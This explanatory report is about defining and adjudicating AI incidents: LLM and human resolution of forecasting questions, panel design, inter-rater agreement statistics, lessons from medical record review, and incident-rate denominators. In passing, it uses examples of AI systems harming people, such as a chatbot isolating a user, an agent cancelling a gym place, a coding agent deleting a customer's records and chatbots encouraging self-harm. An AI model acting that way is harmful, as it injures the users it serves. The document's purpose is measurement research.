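EconoTimes' *Polymarket Puts Bitcoin (BTC) Contract on Satoshi Wallets Into Final Review* describes a comparable market on Polymarket. Its answer depends on activity in wallets that the company Arkham attributes to Satoshi Nakamoto, bitcoin's unknown creator. By 6 December 2026, traders had challenged two proposals to resolve it "yes". The answer could change if Arkham relabelled a wallet, even if no bitcoin had moved.

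It is safer to use the AIID to find possible cases, then have a named adjudicator read the attached reports and apply the question's own definition. An author who wants to count entries instead should specify an archived copy, for example by counting "incidents dated 2027 in the copy of the database archived on 31 March 2028" and ignoring all later changes.

### Language models

A language model can rule on thousands of cases cheaply. The best evidence on how well this works comes from *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026). Their system wrote 1,499 forecasting questions about politics, economics, law and other news, then resolved them a few months later. Three agents running on Gemini 3 Pro searched the web and gave a verdict on each question. If they disagreed, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.5 acted as a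 tiebreaker.

An expert forecaster then carefully resolved 100 of the questions, chosen at random, and found four errors. The system had wrongly resolved one question as "yes" and one as "no", and had answered two that it should have annulled. From this, Bosse and colleagues estimate an error rate of 4.9%, with a 95% interval from 1.6% to 9.8%.

That is good for such a cheap method, but the questions were unusually clear. The system started with 14,073 questions and kept only non-duplicates that other agents rated "great" for quality and clarity and "very certainly" resolvable. Questions about whether a chatbot harmed someone's mental health would rarely pass this filter, so the error rate on them would probably be higher.

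The system was also poor at recognising when a question had no valid answer. The expert annulled three of the 100 questions, and the system caught only one of them. The Gemini agents alone would have annulled none of the 1,499 questions. They tended to trust the short extracts in search results without checking whether the question allowed that source.

Agents also struggled to establish that an event had not happened when it was unlikely to have been widely reported if it had. This matters a great deal for subtle harm. If a companion chatbot slowly isolates a user from her friends, a web search will probably find nothing, and a model could easily answer "no" as a result. Today's models are much stronger than those in the study and may make fewer such mistakes, but they can't find unpublished evidence.

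Even with help from AI, a person took an average of 13 minutes to check each question carefully, or about 325 hours for all 1,499. The Gemini agents disagreed on only 131 questions, which a person could check in about 28 hours. A good arrangement would be for models to rule first and people to check every disagreement, plus a random sample of the unanimous verdicts. The sample is necessary because the agents can all make the same mistake.

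### How many judges a panel needs

Suppose each judge gets 10% of cases wrong, and one judge's mistakes have nothing to do with another's. A majority of three is wrong if exactly two judges err or if all three do:

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.027 + 0.001 = 2.8%

Adding two judges thus removes almost three quarters of the errors. With five judges the figure falls to 0.9%, and with seven to 0.3%.

This depends on the judges' mistakes being independent, which they often aren't. In the gym case, one judge might read the ABC's story, another the BBC's and a third The Next Web's, but all three would be relying on the same message from the agent. If the agent never cancelled anything, they would all be wrong, and adding more judges who read the same stories wouldn't help.

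The table gives the chance that most judges are wrong when misleading evidence fools every judge at once in a given share of cases. Each judge also makes separate mistakes, which bring that judge's total error rate to 10%.

| Judges | No shared errors | Shared errors in 5% of cases | Shared errors in 8% of cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 3 | 2.8% | 5.8% | 8.1% |
| 5 | 0.9% | 5.1% | 8.0% |
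| 7 | 0.3% | 5.0% | 8.0% |

In the last column, going from one judge to three reduces the error by only about two percentage points instead of seven, and adding four more makes almost no difference.

A shared bias can be worse than a shared source, because adding judges can make the panel more likely to be wrong. Suppose most judges don't take psychological harm seriously, so that each has a 60% chance of wrongly rejecting a genuine case. A panel of three that decides by majority will then be wrong 65% of the time, and a panel of seven 71%.

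Identical copies of an agent probably repeat some of each other's mistakes. Two of Bosse and colleagues' three Gemini agents had identical instructions, and they disagreed with each other on 70 questions. The third, which had different instructions, disagreed with each of them on 100 or more, although this may simply be because its instructions were worse.

An author can make judges more independent by choosing people with different backgrounds and having them write down their verdicts before they talk to each other. The author could also ask one judge to look for evidence that doesn't come from the main source, such as the gym's own booking records.

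Three judges are enough for most purposes, and the third needs to hear a case only when the first two disagree, because otherwise a third vote can't change the majority. If each judge errs independently in 10% of cases, the first two will disagree in 18% of cases, so the panel will need an average of 2.18 verdicts per case. At 13 minutes per verdict, 100 cases would take 47 hours instead of 65, with the same results.

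### Clauses for a dispute

A definition used for a bet or a contract could include these clauses, with the names and dates changed to suit:

> A panel of the three people named in the annex decides by majority and publishes its reasons. If a member cannot serve, the next available person on the annex's reserve list takes their place. If the list runs out, the institution named in the annex appoints someone. Nobody may judge a case if they have a bet on the outcome, or if in the past two years they have worked for, or directly owned shares in, a company whose AI system is involved. The event must happen by 31 December 2027. The panel considers evidence published by 31 March 2028 and rules by 30 April 2028. Within 14 days of the ruling, any participant may appeal on the ground that the panel overlooked evidence published in time or misapplied the definition. Three people from the reserve list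 who have not judged the case decide the appeal, and their decision is final. The panel annuls the question only if a required source has disappeared and has no equivalent, or if the wording has two reasonable readings that give different answers. Doubt about the facts is not a reason to annul.

The successor clause matters more the longer a question runs. The 2019 council would have been a poor choice for a question about 2030. Sources can disappear too, and *Types of specification problems in forecasting* gives the example of a media outlet that closes before the question resolves. By default, Metaculus replaces a defunct source with a functional equivalent, but a question's author can override this by stating that only the original source counts.

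The conflict rule applies only to companies involved in the case because many of the people who best understand AI systems work for AI developers. Excluding all of them would make the panel more independent, but its members might not be able to read an agent's logs. People who argue before the panel can also have conflicts. Metaculus asks forecasters to report theirs when they join a discussion about how a question should resolve.

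A dispute over bitcoin shows why a question needs an evidence cutoff. A Polymarket question asked whether the company Strategy would sell any bitcoin by 31 May 2026. Strategy disclosed that it had sold 32 bitcoin between 26 and 31 May, yet 98.6% of the voting power supported "no", according to The Block's *Polymarket's UMA vote upholds 'No' outcome on Strategy bitcoin sale market*. A disclosure covering the whole period could hardly have appeared before the deadline. Traders would have had much less to argue about if the question had stated whether a sale made before the deadline counted when the evidence came later. The sample clause avoids this problem by setting separate deadlines for the event and the evidence.

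An appeal should go to different people than the ones who made the first decision. On Polymarket, a disputed proposal can be made again and go to a second vote, but Polymarket Guide notes that both votes will probably reach the same conclusion if nothing has changed in between. Metaculus sometimes corrects a resolution that was wrong given the information available at the time. But it demands stronger evidence for complaints about unclear wording if nobody raised the problem before the question closed. That is a good rule, because otherwise a trader could notice an ambiguity and mention it only after losing.

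Metaculus has two ways to end a question without an answer. It resolves a question as *ambiguous* when nobody can tell what happened, and *annuls* it when the facts are clear but the question doesn't fit them. Neither counts towards anyone's score. *What will be the best score in the 2019/2020 Winograd Schema AI* (Anthony, 2018), a question about a test of language understanding, drew forecasts from 77 people and resolved as ambiguous.

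The sample clause doesn't need the first category, because the standard of proof already covers uncertain facts. The answer is "no" unless the evidence makes the event more likely than not. Unclear wording is harder to handle, because if the panel picks one reading, people who reasonably relied on the other lose, but annulling the question wastes everyone's work.

An adjudicator for an incident database or a reporting law can't annul a disputed case, because the database's editor still has to file the report somewhere and the company still has to know whether to notify the regulator. The adjudicator should choose one interpretation of the definition and publish it, so that the same wording is applied the same way next time.

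Frequent annulment also makes subtle harms look less common than they are, because more of those cases are unclear. Suppose a panel considers 100 genuine cases of physical injury and 100 of psychological harm, and annuls 2 of the first and 30 of the second. The published totals would be 98 and 70, although the two kinds of harm were equally common. The panel should therefore publish the number of annulled cases for each kind of harm.

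## Measuring whether judges agree

A panel's ruling can settle one dispute but doesn't show whether a second panel would have decided the same way. To find out, an author has to give different people the same cases and compare their answers, preferably before anyone bets on the definition or has to obey it.

### Running a pilot

The person writing the definition first assembles 30 to 50 case files, including some obvious incidents, some obvious non-incidents and many cases in between. Every judge gets the same documents and does no outside research, because otherwise two judges might disagree only because one found a better news story. The judges should not have helped to write the definition, since anyone who did will remember what a vague clause was supposed to mean. Working separately, they assess every clause for each case, note the passage they relied on, and only then give a verdict.

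The clause-by-clause answers matter because judges can reach the same verdict for incompatible reasons. Suppose two judges both reject the gym waitlist case:

| Clause | Judge 1 | Judge 2 |
|---|---|---|
| An AI system caused the loss | Yes | Yes |
| The loss is large enough to count | No | Yes |
| The evidence is strong enough | Yes | No |
| Verdict | Not an incident | Not an incident |

In a pilot that recorded only verdicts, this would look like a success. But if the next file contains a gym's own log proving that an agent cancelled someone's place, judge 2 will count the case and judge 1 won't.

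The author then traces each disagreement to the clause that caused it and asks why the judges differed. If they understood a word differently, new wording can help. If the file lacks a fact, the definition needs a rule for missing facts. If the judges gave the same evidence different weight, an example case with a ruling will probably help more than adding another adjective to the definition. If one judge overlooked a page, the definition needs no change.

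A revised definition needs testing on new cases, ideally with new judges, because wording that an author has adjusted to fit 30 cases will naturally fit those 30. More cases also make the estimate of agreement more precise. If two judges agree on eight of ten cases, their true rate of agreement could plausibly be anywhere from about 44% to 97%. If they agree on 41 of 50, the range narrows to roughly 69% to 91%.

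### Raw agreement and kappa

*Raw agreement* is the share of cases on which two judges give the same answer. It makes a definition of a rare event look better than it is. Suppose two editors sort 1,000 reports, each marks 10% of them as incidents, and they agree on 90% of all reports:

| | Editor B: incident | Editor B: not an incident |
|---|---|---|
| Editor A: incident | 50 | 50 |
| Editor A: not an incident | 50 | 850 |

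Most of that agreement is on reports that neither editor marked as an incident. Both editors marked only 50 of the 150 reports that at least one of them considered an incident.

*Cohen's kappa* (κ) corrects for the agreement that two judges would reach by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If each editor marked 10% of reports as incidents at random, both would mark 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of reports and neither would mark 0.9 × 0.9 = 81%. Chance agreement is therefore 82%, and kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.44. The editors achieved a little under half of the possible agreement beyond chance. An editor who never marked anything would also agree with editor B on 90% of reports, but kappa would be zero.

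A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and a negative kappa means less agreement than chance would produce. Researchers conventionally call values from 0.21 to 0.40 "fair", from 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate" and from 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial". An author can't judge from these labels whether a definition is good enough for a particular bet or law.

Kappa has its own weakness when events are rare. Take two judges who each get 10% of cases wrong, independently of each other and whether or not the case is really an incident. Their raw agreement is always 82%, but their kappa depends on which cases they see:

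| True incidents in the sample | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 82% | 0.64 |
| 10% | 82% | 0.39 |
| 2% | 82% | 0.12 |

The judges are equally careful in every row. Kappa falls because, when true incidents are rare, most of the cases the judges mark as incidents are mistakes, and they rarely make the same mistake. So a kappa from a pilot where half the files are incidents will overstate how well judges agree on an ordinary stream of reports. Two kappas are also hard to compare unless their samples had a similar share of incidents.

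*Adverse event detection by medical record review is reproducible* (Klein, Rennenberg and colleagues, 2018) provides an extreme example. A committee at a Dutch hospital reviewed the records of patients who had died, then reviewed 50 of them again some years later without seeing its earlier answers. One question was whether a harm caused by medical care might have contributed to the death. For the 22 harms that the committee found both times, it answered "yes" 21 times in the first round and 22 times in the second. Raw agreement was 95%, yet kappa was exactly zero, because a committee that nearly always says "yes" would agree with itself that often by chance. Neither number is much use here, because the sample had almost no cases that could have tested the question.

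One remedy is to report agreement on "yes" and on "no" separately. Positive agreement is twice the number of cases that both judges marked "yes", divided by the total number of "yes" marks they made. For the two editors, it is 100 / 200, or 50%, while negative agreement is 1,700 / 1,800, or 94%. The Dutch study *Adverse events at the end of life of hospital patients* reports 63.0% positive and 75.4% negative agreement on whether medical care had harmed a patient. Publishing the full two-by-two table lets readers calculate whichever figure they want.

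### Evidence on AI incidents

The published comparisons for AI incidents are small. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a pilot on ten entries from the AIID. The tracker uses a language model to classify AIID entries by severity of harm, risk level under the EU AI Act, cause, broad type of risk and narrower type of risk. Two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research classified the ten incidents separately, using only the attached reports. They then discussed their differences and agreed on labels, which MIT used to test eight models.

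Severity and EU risk level have ordered categories, so MIT measured agreement on them with a weighted kappa, which treats a 2 against a 3 as a smaller disagreement than a 1 against a 4. The two reviewers' kappa was 0.56 for EU risk level and only 0.31 for severity. The severity figure is more worrying for anyone writing a harm threshold, because the reviewers had the same written criteria and the same reports but often disagreed about how bad the harm was.

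Several models matched or exceeded the human figure on severity, cause and broad type of risk without any changes to their instructions. On EU risk level, four of the eight had a negative kappa. Across all the models and instructions that MIT tried, 57% of the errors on this question put the risk too low and 43% too high, so the models had trouble telling the levels apart rather than simply being lenient.

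MIT then asked one of the models, Claude Opus 4.6, to read the models' reasoning, especially where their ratings differed from the consensus, and suggest five clarifications. With all five added to its instructions, Opus 4.6 matched or exceeded the human figure on all five classifications. This suggests that unclear wording caused at least part of the problem. But MIT tested the clarifications on the same ten incidents that had prompted them, and with so few incidents, one changed answer moves the rate of exact matches by ten percentage points. Opus 4.6 may also have done best partly because it had written the clarifications itself. MIT rightly plans to hold back some human-reviewed incidents to check later performance.

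The comparison with humans also favours the models. Two reviewers who discuss a case usually correct some of each other's mistakes, so their consensus is easier to agree with than either reviewer's first answer. A model no better than one reviewer could therefore score above the human figure.

Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, compared a model with each human judge instead. They had built a tool that searches an incident database for entries matching a precise question, and they tested it on one question about injuries from autonomous vehicles and another about chatbots. Three people judged a sample of entries for the first and four for the second. Claude 3.5 Haiku, an older and smaller model, judged them once. An entry matched only if it involved both the right subject and the right kind of harmful event. These are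 the average kappas:

| Decision | Two humans | Model and a human |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicles: right subject | 0.67 | 0.77 |
| Vehicles: right harmful event | 0.80 | 0.51 |
| Vehicles: full match | 0.56 | 0.69 |
| Chatbots: right subject | 0.51 | 0.41 |
| Chatbots: right harmful event | 0.87 | 0.83 |
| Chatbots: full match | 0.68 | 0.81 |

The model agreed with people on the final decision at least as well as they agreed with each other, even though it was much worse than they were at recognising the harmful event in the vehicle cases. The people agreed less on the full match for vehicles than on either of its parts, which can happen when disagreement on one part is enough to change the verdict.

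Mengesha and colleagues call this a sanity check, with too little data to show that the model and the humans are equivalent. One rater agreed perfectly with the model on the full match for chatbots, and they suspect this rater may have seen the model's labels. They deliberately sampled full matches, partial matches and non-matches, so the same judges could well have a lower kappa on the whole database, where nearly every entry is a non-match.

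Paeth and colleagues describe annotating 214 incidents with CSET's labels, which separate tangible from intangible harm, but they give no agreement figure. Repeated revisions to the definitions, examples and procedure reduced the differences between annotators but did not remove them. Paeth and colleagues attribute some of the remaining differences to annotators' different cultural and personal experiences. This explanation fits intangible harm especially well, because whether a message is degrading often depends on local norms.

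OpenAI's figure of 71% to 77% agreement among clinicians is raw agreement, and the correction for chance depends on how many replies they considered undesirable. If each clinician rejected half of them, kappa would be between 0.42 and 0.54. If each rejected a fifth, chance agreement would be 68% and kappa only 0.09 to 0.28. OpenAI chose difficult conversations, which makes the first assumption more realistic, and it describes the reliability as fair. But the clinicians were judging whether a reply in front of them was acceptable, which is easier than judging whether it harmed the person who read it.

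### The record from medicine

Medicine has decades of evidence on a very similar task. A doctor reads a patient's file and decides whether treatment rather than illness caused a harm, and then whether better care would have prevented it. The second decision is much like the but-for test, since the doctor has to imagine what would have happened with better care.

In 2001, Rodney Hayward and Timothy Hofer published a study of 111 deaths at seven US veterans' hospitals. Its title described preventability as "in the eye of the reviewer". According to KFF Health News' *JAMA Report Says IOM Medical Errors Study Overestimated Number of Deadly Mistakes*, the reviewing doctors thought optimal care could have prevented 22.7% of the deaths, but rated only 6% "probably or definitely preventable".

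In *Reviewing deaths in British and US hospitals*, Manaseki-Holland, Lilford and colleagues (2016) reanalysed those reviews along with 653 reviews of 191 deaths in England and Wales. They calculated *reliability*, the share of variation in ratings that comes from real differences between cases rather than from differences between reviewers or random inconsistency. The reliability of a single review was 0.23 in the American data and 0.27 in the British. About three quarters of the variation was therefore noise, although all the reviewers were experienced doctors who had trained for the task.

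Agreement in these samples was not unusually low. Manaseki-Holland, Lilford and colleagues (2019) reviewed 23 studies published between 1985 and 2017. Kappa ranged from 0.10 to 0.50 for whether a death was preventable, and from 0.21 to 0.76 for adverse events, which are harms caused by medical care.

### What raised agreement and what did not

Judgments were more consistent about what had happened than about what might have happened. In the Dutch hospital, the committee gave the same answer in both rounds on whether a harm had occurred in 82% of cases, with a kappa of 0.64. On whether the harm was preventable, agreement was 65% and kappa 0.32. The gap was wider when a different specialist studied the file and presented it to the committee the second time. Kappa was then 0.66 for the presence of harm but 0.03 for preventability, which is barely better than chance, though the preventability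 figure was based on only about a dozen cases.

Klein and colleagues suspect that the lack of a clear definition of preventability was to blame, but other evidence suggests that better wording won't help much. *Methods for evaluating adverse drug event preventability in emergency department patients* compared three ways of deciding whether a harm from medication was preventable. One relied on best practice, one on whether somebody had made an error, and one on an algorithm. Agreement between clinicians was almost identical for all three, with kappas from 0.53 to 0.55. When clinicians had to separate "definitely" from "probably" preventable, kappa fell to between 0.30 and 0.40.

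A finer scale did not make the reviews more reliable either. The British and American doctors rated each death on a five-point scale and also from 0 to 100. The reliability of a single review was 0.27 on both scales in Britain, and 0.23 and 0.22 respectively in the United States. Replacing "did the chatbot cause the crisis?" with "how likely is it, from 0 to 100, that the chatbot caused the crisis?" will produce more detailed answers but probably not more consistent ones. It would be better to replace part of the question with something judges can look up, such as whether the delusion first appears in the chatbot's messages or the user's.

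Agreement figures are highest after judges discuss their cases, but these figures are easy to misread. In *A framework to assess patient-reported adverse outcomes arising during hospitalization* (Okoniewska, Santana and colleagues, 2016), three doctors judged, in pairs, whether medical care had caused problems that patients reported after going home. The pairs' kappas were between 0.14 and 0.33. The doctors then re-rated the cases, meeting to discuss those they had disagreed on, and the kappas rose to between 0.62 and 0.76.

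When doctors agree after discussing a case, their agreement shows that they persuaded each other, not that other doctors would have agreed with them. In an experiment by Hofer and colleagues (2000), doctors rated whether medical care had caused a problem, discussed the case in pairs, and rated it again. Reliability rose from 0.46 to 0.71 within pairs, but only from 0.36 to 0.40 between doctors in different pairs, because each pair had settled on its own answer. MIT's consensus labels have the same limitation, since two other reviewers might have reached a different consensus on the same ten incidents.

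Whoever runs a pilot should calculate agreement from the answers judges gave before discussing them. Discussion afterwards is still useful for finding which clause caused a disagreement.

Collecting more independent reviews does raise reliability. If one review has reliability r, the average of n reviews has reliability

n × r / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

| Reliability of one review | Average of three | Reviews needed to reach 0.8 |
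|---|---|---|
| 0.25 (preventable deaths, Britain and the US) | 0.50 | 12 |
| 0.35 | 0.62 | 8 |
| 0.64 (presence of harm, Dutch committee) | 0.84 | 3 |

In a 2019 review, Manaseki-Holland and colleagues estimate that, at a kappa of 0.35, a high-stakes decision about a single case would need 8 reviews to reach a reliability of 0.8 and 17 to reach 0.9.

Three judges are enough if each makes few mistakes, as might be the case when they decide whether a court filing contained an invented citation. When they decide whether a chatbot caused a breakdown, they may be no more consistent than doctors judging preventable deaths, and the verdicts of a three-judge panel would then still be about half noise or more. The author can use the pilot to find out which situation applies. Few people will pay for 12 reviews of every case, so if the pilot gives a kappa of around 0.25, it is usually better to rewrite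 or drop the clause.

### When agreement misleads

Agreement measures whether a definition is resolvable, not whether it is valid, so a crude rule can score very well. If psychological harm counted only when the user went to hospital, judges with the hospital records would agree almost perfectly. But they would all exclude the case of a woman whose companion chatbot turned her against her friends if she never went to hospital.

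As a precaution, the author can list before the pilot which cases the definition should include and exclude, then report how well the judges matched that list as well as how often they agreed. For example, the judges might agree on 48 of 50 cases but include only 9 of the 20 that the author wanted to count. If a revised definition lowers agreement to 44 cases but leads the judges to include 17 of those 20, most users should prefer it. The author's list is one person's opinion, so people affected by the definition should help choose the cases.

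Judges can also agree because they share a bias. Manaseki-Holland and colleagues point out that doctors tend to judge care more harshly when they know the patient did badly. If every doctor on a panel does this, they will agree more often even though more of their verdicts are wrong.

Models may also share biases because they learn from much of the same text or belong to the same family. Half of the eight models in MIT's pilot were versions of Claude. When MIT ran each model three times on the same incidents, Opus 4.6 was the most consistent, repeating its answers 94% of the time on average. Consistency helps keep a database stable, but it doesn't establish that the ratings are accurate, because a model that rated every incident "minimal risk" would score 100%.

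An author can look for shared bias by changing a fact that shouldn't matter under the definition. For example, in the file on a coding agent that deleted a customer's records, the author could replace the name of a famous AI company with an invented one, then give both versions to the same models in separate sessions. If most of them call the first version an incident and the second only a software fault, their agreement on the original file came from the company's name. Human judges would remember the first version, so half of them should get each file. The same method can test for the doctors' bias. In one file the customer would lose everything, in the other a backup would happen to survive, and the judges would be asked whether the developer had taken reasonable precautions.

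## How the definition changes the measured incident rate

An incident total can rise because AI systems are doing more harm, but also because more people use them, journalists pay more attention, or an editor starts counting something new. Even if judges agree on every case, readers can't tell from the total which of these caused the rise, because agreement only makes the count consistent with its definition.

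### Why the databases' totals differ

In spring 2026 the AIID contained 1,460 incidents, according to Mengesha and colleagues, while AIM contained 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards. The table also includes earlier totals from Agarwal and Nene's *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure* (2025) and a later total from the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*.

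| Date | AIID | AIM | AIAAIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | 759 incidents | | 1,009 incidents, 411 issues |
| Spring 2026 | 1,460 incidents | 9,218 incidents, 5,312 hazards | |
| July 2026 | About 1,600 incidents | | |
| November 2026 | | About 19,027 incidents and hazards | |

The July figure is approximate because the AIID's numbering, which had reached 1618 by then, has gaps where entries were merged. AIM's live total isn't stable either. In September 2026, one copy of the OECD's page showed about 17,048 entries and another showed about 17,629, although both listed entries from the same week. Merging or relabelling old entries could explain the difference.

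The definition explains part of the gap between the two. The AIID doesn't count hazards as incidents, so the fair comparison is with AIM's 9,218 incidents, which is six times the AIID's total instead of ten. AIM also labels some events as incidents that the AIID's rules would probably exclude. Of 16 consecutive entries dated 12 and 13 November 2026, AIM labelled 11 as incidents, and at least four of those would have trouble getting into the AIID:

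- an outage of Microsoft services, which AIM counted because the AI assistant Copilot went down with the rest, although the company denied that AI caused the failure;
- a study which found that chatbots recommended fake or risky shops in 4% to 15% of answers, but which described a pattern and not a particular shopper's loss;
- Ukraine's release of combat videos for training military AI, where any harm from the new systems would come later;
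- a lawsuit against AI companies that cites earlier cyberattacks.

If the same share of all of AIM's incidents failed the AIID's rules, about 5,900 would remain, still four times the AIID's total. Eleven entries are far too few for a reliable estimate, but the definition probably doesn't explain the whole gap.

The two databases also find their material differently. AIM's language models can sort as much news as its news service supplies, while the AIID depends on people sending in reports. By spring 2026 the AIID had received 5,866 submissions, including 4,932 from 123 named contributors, most of whom submit stories they happen to come across.

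AIM's processing creates duplicates too. It groups articles within a rolling four-day window, so two stories about the same event can become separate entries if they appear further apart. Suppose a robotaxi injures a cyclist on 1 March, a regulator opens an investigation on 20 March, and the cyclist sues in June. AIM could record three incidents, while the AIID would have one entry with three reports attached. AIM also picks up stories that describe a trend or combine several cases, so a magazine article about five lawsuits can become a sixth incident.

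A broad definition can include harm that no AI system's behaviour caused. Agarwal and Nene object to AIAAIC entries about smog from gas turbines at an xAI data centre and industrial waste from a Microsoft data centre. These entries make sense in a collection about the AI industry's effects, but they would distort a count of what AI systems do.

Even one database's growth is hard to interpret. *AI Incident Roundup* reports 101 new AIID entries for August to October 2025 (Atherton, 2025), 108 and 109 for the next two quarters (Atherton, February 2026; Atherton, May 2026), and 148 for May to July 2026 (Atherton, 2026). The last figure is 36% higher than the one before it, but at least 15 of the 148 entries concern Kosovo, because Atherton noticed reports of manipulated media around an election there and searched for older cases. Similar searches of Balkan media in the spring added events from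 2023 and 2024. The total for a past year can therefore keep rising long after the year ends, and the most recent year is the least complete.

### One question, several answers

Mengesha and colleagues studied how often chatbots respond badly to Americans who talk about suicide or self-harm. They wrote the question in a four-part form called SORT, modelled on one that doctors use to frame clinical questions:

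| Part | What it specifies | In this study |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Who or what is at risk | Conversations between US users and chatbots |
| Opportunity | What exposes the subject to the harm | The user seeks support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm |
| Risk event | The harm to count | The chatbot encourages suicidal thoughts or self-harm, or fails to discourage them |
| Timeframe | The period of observation | A calendar year |

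The question is then how many of these conversations in which the user seeks support include a bad reply from the chatbot each year. The subject and opportunity define the denominator, and the risk event defines the numerator, so an author who fills in all four parts has to say what the count is out of. Here the risk event is a bad reply, whether or not the user later came to harm.

Mengesha and colleagues tried to answer the question from both databases and from a model of their own:

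| Measure | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching AIID entries | 2 | 12 | 6 times |
| Harm count for those entries | 2 | 10,014–110,025 | At least 5,000 times |
| Matching AIM entries | 8 | 77 | Almost 10 times |
| Individual cases in AIM after cleaning | 1 | 3 | 3 times |
| Modelled conversations with a bad reply | 2.4 million | 4 million | 1.7 times |

The very large harm count for 2025 comes from a language model that read each AIID entry and estimated how many harms it contained. Six of the 12 entries concern individual people, three report safety tests, and three are composites. Two of the composites account for nearly the whole count. One covers chatbot characters that seem designed to promote harms such as suicide, and the other covers OpenAI's disclosure of how many users show signs of suicidal thinking.

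Counting that disclosure as harm is a mistake, because it describes users who might need support and doesn't describe bad replies. Counting it also means that measured harm rose because a company published a statistic, when a competitor that didn't publish one would have added nothing to the count.

Cleaning removed 81 of the 85 AIM matches across the two years, which shows how much duplicates and composites can matter. This topic is probably an extreme case, because lawsuits keep the same few deaths in the news for months.

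### Dividing by exposure

None of these counts shows whether chatbots became safer to use, because many more people used them in 2025. That requires dividing by *exposure*, the number of occasions on which the harm could have occurred. Mengesha and colleagues estimate that users sought support in about 4 million conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025:

- 2024: 2.4 million / 4 million = 60%
- 2025: 4 million / 12 million = about 33%

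The rate in 2025 was therefore about 0.56 times the rate in 2024, although the total number of bad replies rose by two thirds. The paper inverts the fraction, giving the calculation as 3/1.7 = 0.55. In fact, 3/1.7 is about 1.8, which would mean the rate had risen. The paper's conclusion that the rate fell is still correct for its figures.

To estimate exposure, Mengesha and colleagues start with the number of weekly ChatGPT users, scale it up using shares of web traffic to include other chatbots, and keep the 18% of users who are in the United States. The result is 34 million American users a week in January 2024 and 243 million in December 2025. The second number is suspiciously high, since by their own figures only about 249 million American adults use the internet. The method probably double-counts people who use two chatbots.

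The rest of the model comes from OpenAI's figures, and it needs several assumptions:

- OpenAI's figure of 0.15% of weekly users with explicit signs of suicidal planning held in every week since January 2024.
- Each of those users had one relevant conversation a week.
- Americans behave like users elsewhere, and people who use other chatbots behave like ChatGPT's users.
- The difficult conversations that OpenAI chose for its tests are typical of all conversations in which people seek this kind of support.
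- Every chatbot gave bad replies as often as ChatGPT's default model did in those tests: about 60% of the time until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October.

The model calculates bad replies by multiplying exposure by the percentages in the last assumption. Dividing the result by exposure gives back those percentages, averaged over the year. The fall from 60% to 33% therefore comes from OpenAI's assessment of its own models, not from the incident databases.

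Some errors would change the estimates but not the direction of change. Suppose only a tenth of the conversations are as difficult as the ones OpenAI tested, and chatbots handle the others well. There would then be 240,000 bad replies in 2024 and 400,000 in 2025, and the rate would still fall by 44%. Or suppose ChatGPT had two thirds of the conversations in 2025 and its competitors didn't improve at all. The overall rate would then be about 42% rather than 33%, but still lower than in 2024. The direction is therefore fairly robust if OpenAI's tests are accurate for ChatGPT.

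Comparing calendar years can also hide changes within a year. In January 2024, the model implies about 31,000 bad replies a week (34 million × 0.15% × 60%). If usage grew steadily, the number reached roughly 150,000 a week in July 2025. By December it was down to 29,000 (243 million × 0.15% × 8%). A yearly comparison shows an increase, even though the weekly number was almost the same in the first and last months. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't detect a rise and fall within one period.

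They classify the trend as "mitigating", meaning exposure is growing but harm per exposure isn't. Their other categories are "escalating", "concentrating" (fewer people exposed, but more harm per exposure) and "receding". To account for uncertainty, they repeatedly draw random values around each estimate and record the resulting category. "Mitigating" gets a weight of 59%, "unclassifiable" 32% and "escalating" 10%. But they draw the harm and exposure figures independently, even though both contain the same user numbers. An error in those numbers would cancel out in the rate, so drawing the figures independently overstates how much uncertainty that error adds to the rate. The method also doesn't correct for any bias in OpenAI's tests.

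### Choosing the denominator

An incident rate can fall per conversation while rising per person. Suppose 100 people each have two conversations a week with a chatbot, and 10% of the conversations are harmful, which makes 20 harmful conversations a week. A year later the same people each have ten conversations a week, and 4% are harmful, which makes 40. The rate per conversation has fallen by more than half, while the rate per person has doubled. A developer comparing two versions of a model needs the rate per conversation, but a health ministry is more likely to need the rate per person.

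A convenient denominator may not measure exposure. The OECD points out that AI incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news, and its *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) tracks how coverage shifts between 14 themes. These shares are useful for studying the press, but they can fall without anyone being safer. If incident stories rise from 100 to 150 while product launches push all AI stories from 1,000 to 2,500, the share falls from 10% to 6%.

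### When a classifier makes mistakes

The false positives that could inflate OpenAI's figures can affect any measure of a rare harm. Two numbers describe a classifier's errors. *Sensitivity* is the share of real cases that it finds, and *specificity* is the share of harmless cases that it correctly leaves alone. The share it reports is:

measured share = true share × sensitivity + (1 − true share) × (1 − specificity)

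Suppose 0.1% of conversations are harmful, and a classifier has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 99%. The measured share is 0.001 × 0.8 + 0.999 × 0.01, or about 1.08%, which is almost 11 times the true share. In a million conversations, the classifier flags 800 of the 1,000 harmful ones and 9,990 harmless ones, so only about 7% of the conversations it flags are harmful.

The same errors can hide a real trend or create a false one:

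| What changes | Measured share |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.08% |
| The true share doubles to 0.2% | 1.16% |
| Sensitivity improves to 90% | 1.09% |
| Specificity falls to 98% | 2.08% |

If harm doubles, the measured share of harmful conversations rises by only 7%, whereas a slightly less accurate classifier nearly doubles that share. Changing the definition can have the same effect. For example, adding "or makes the user uncomfortable" to the description of a harmful reply will probably make the classifier flag more harmless conversations.

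If both error rates are known, the formula can run backwards. The epidemiologists Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978:

true share = (measured share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

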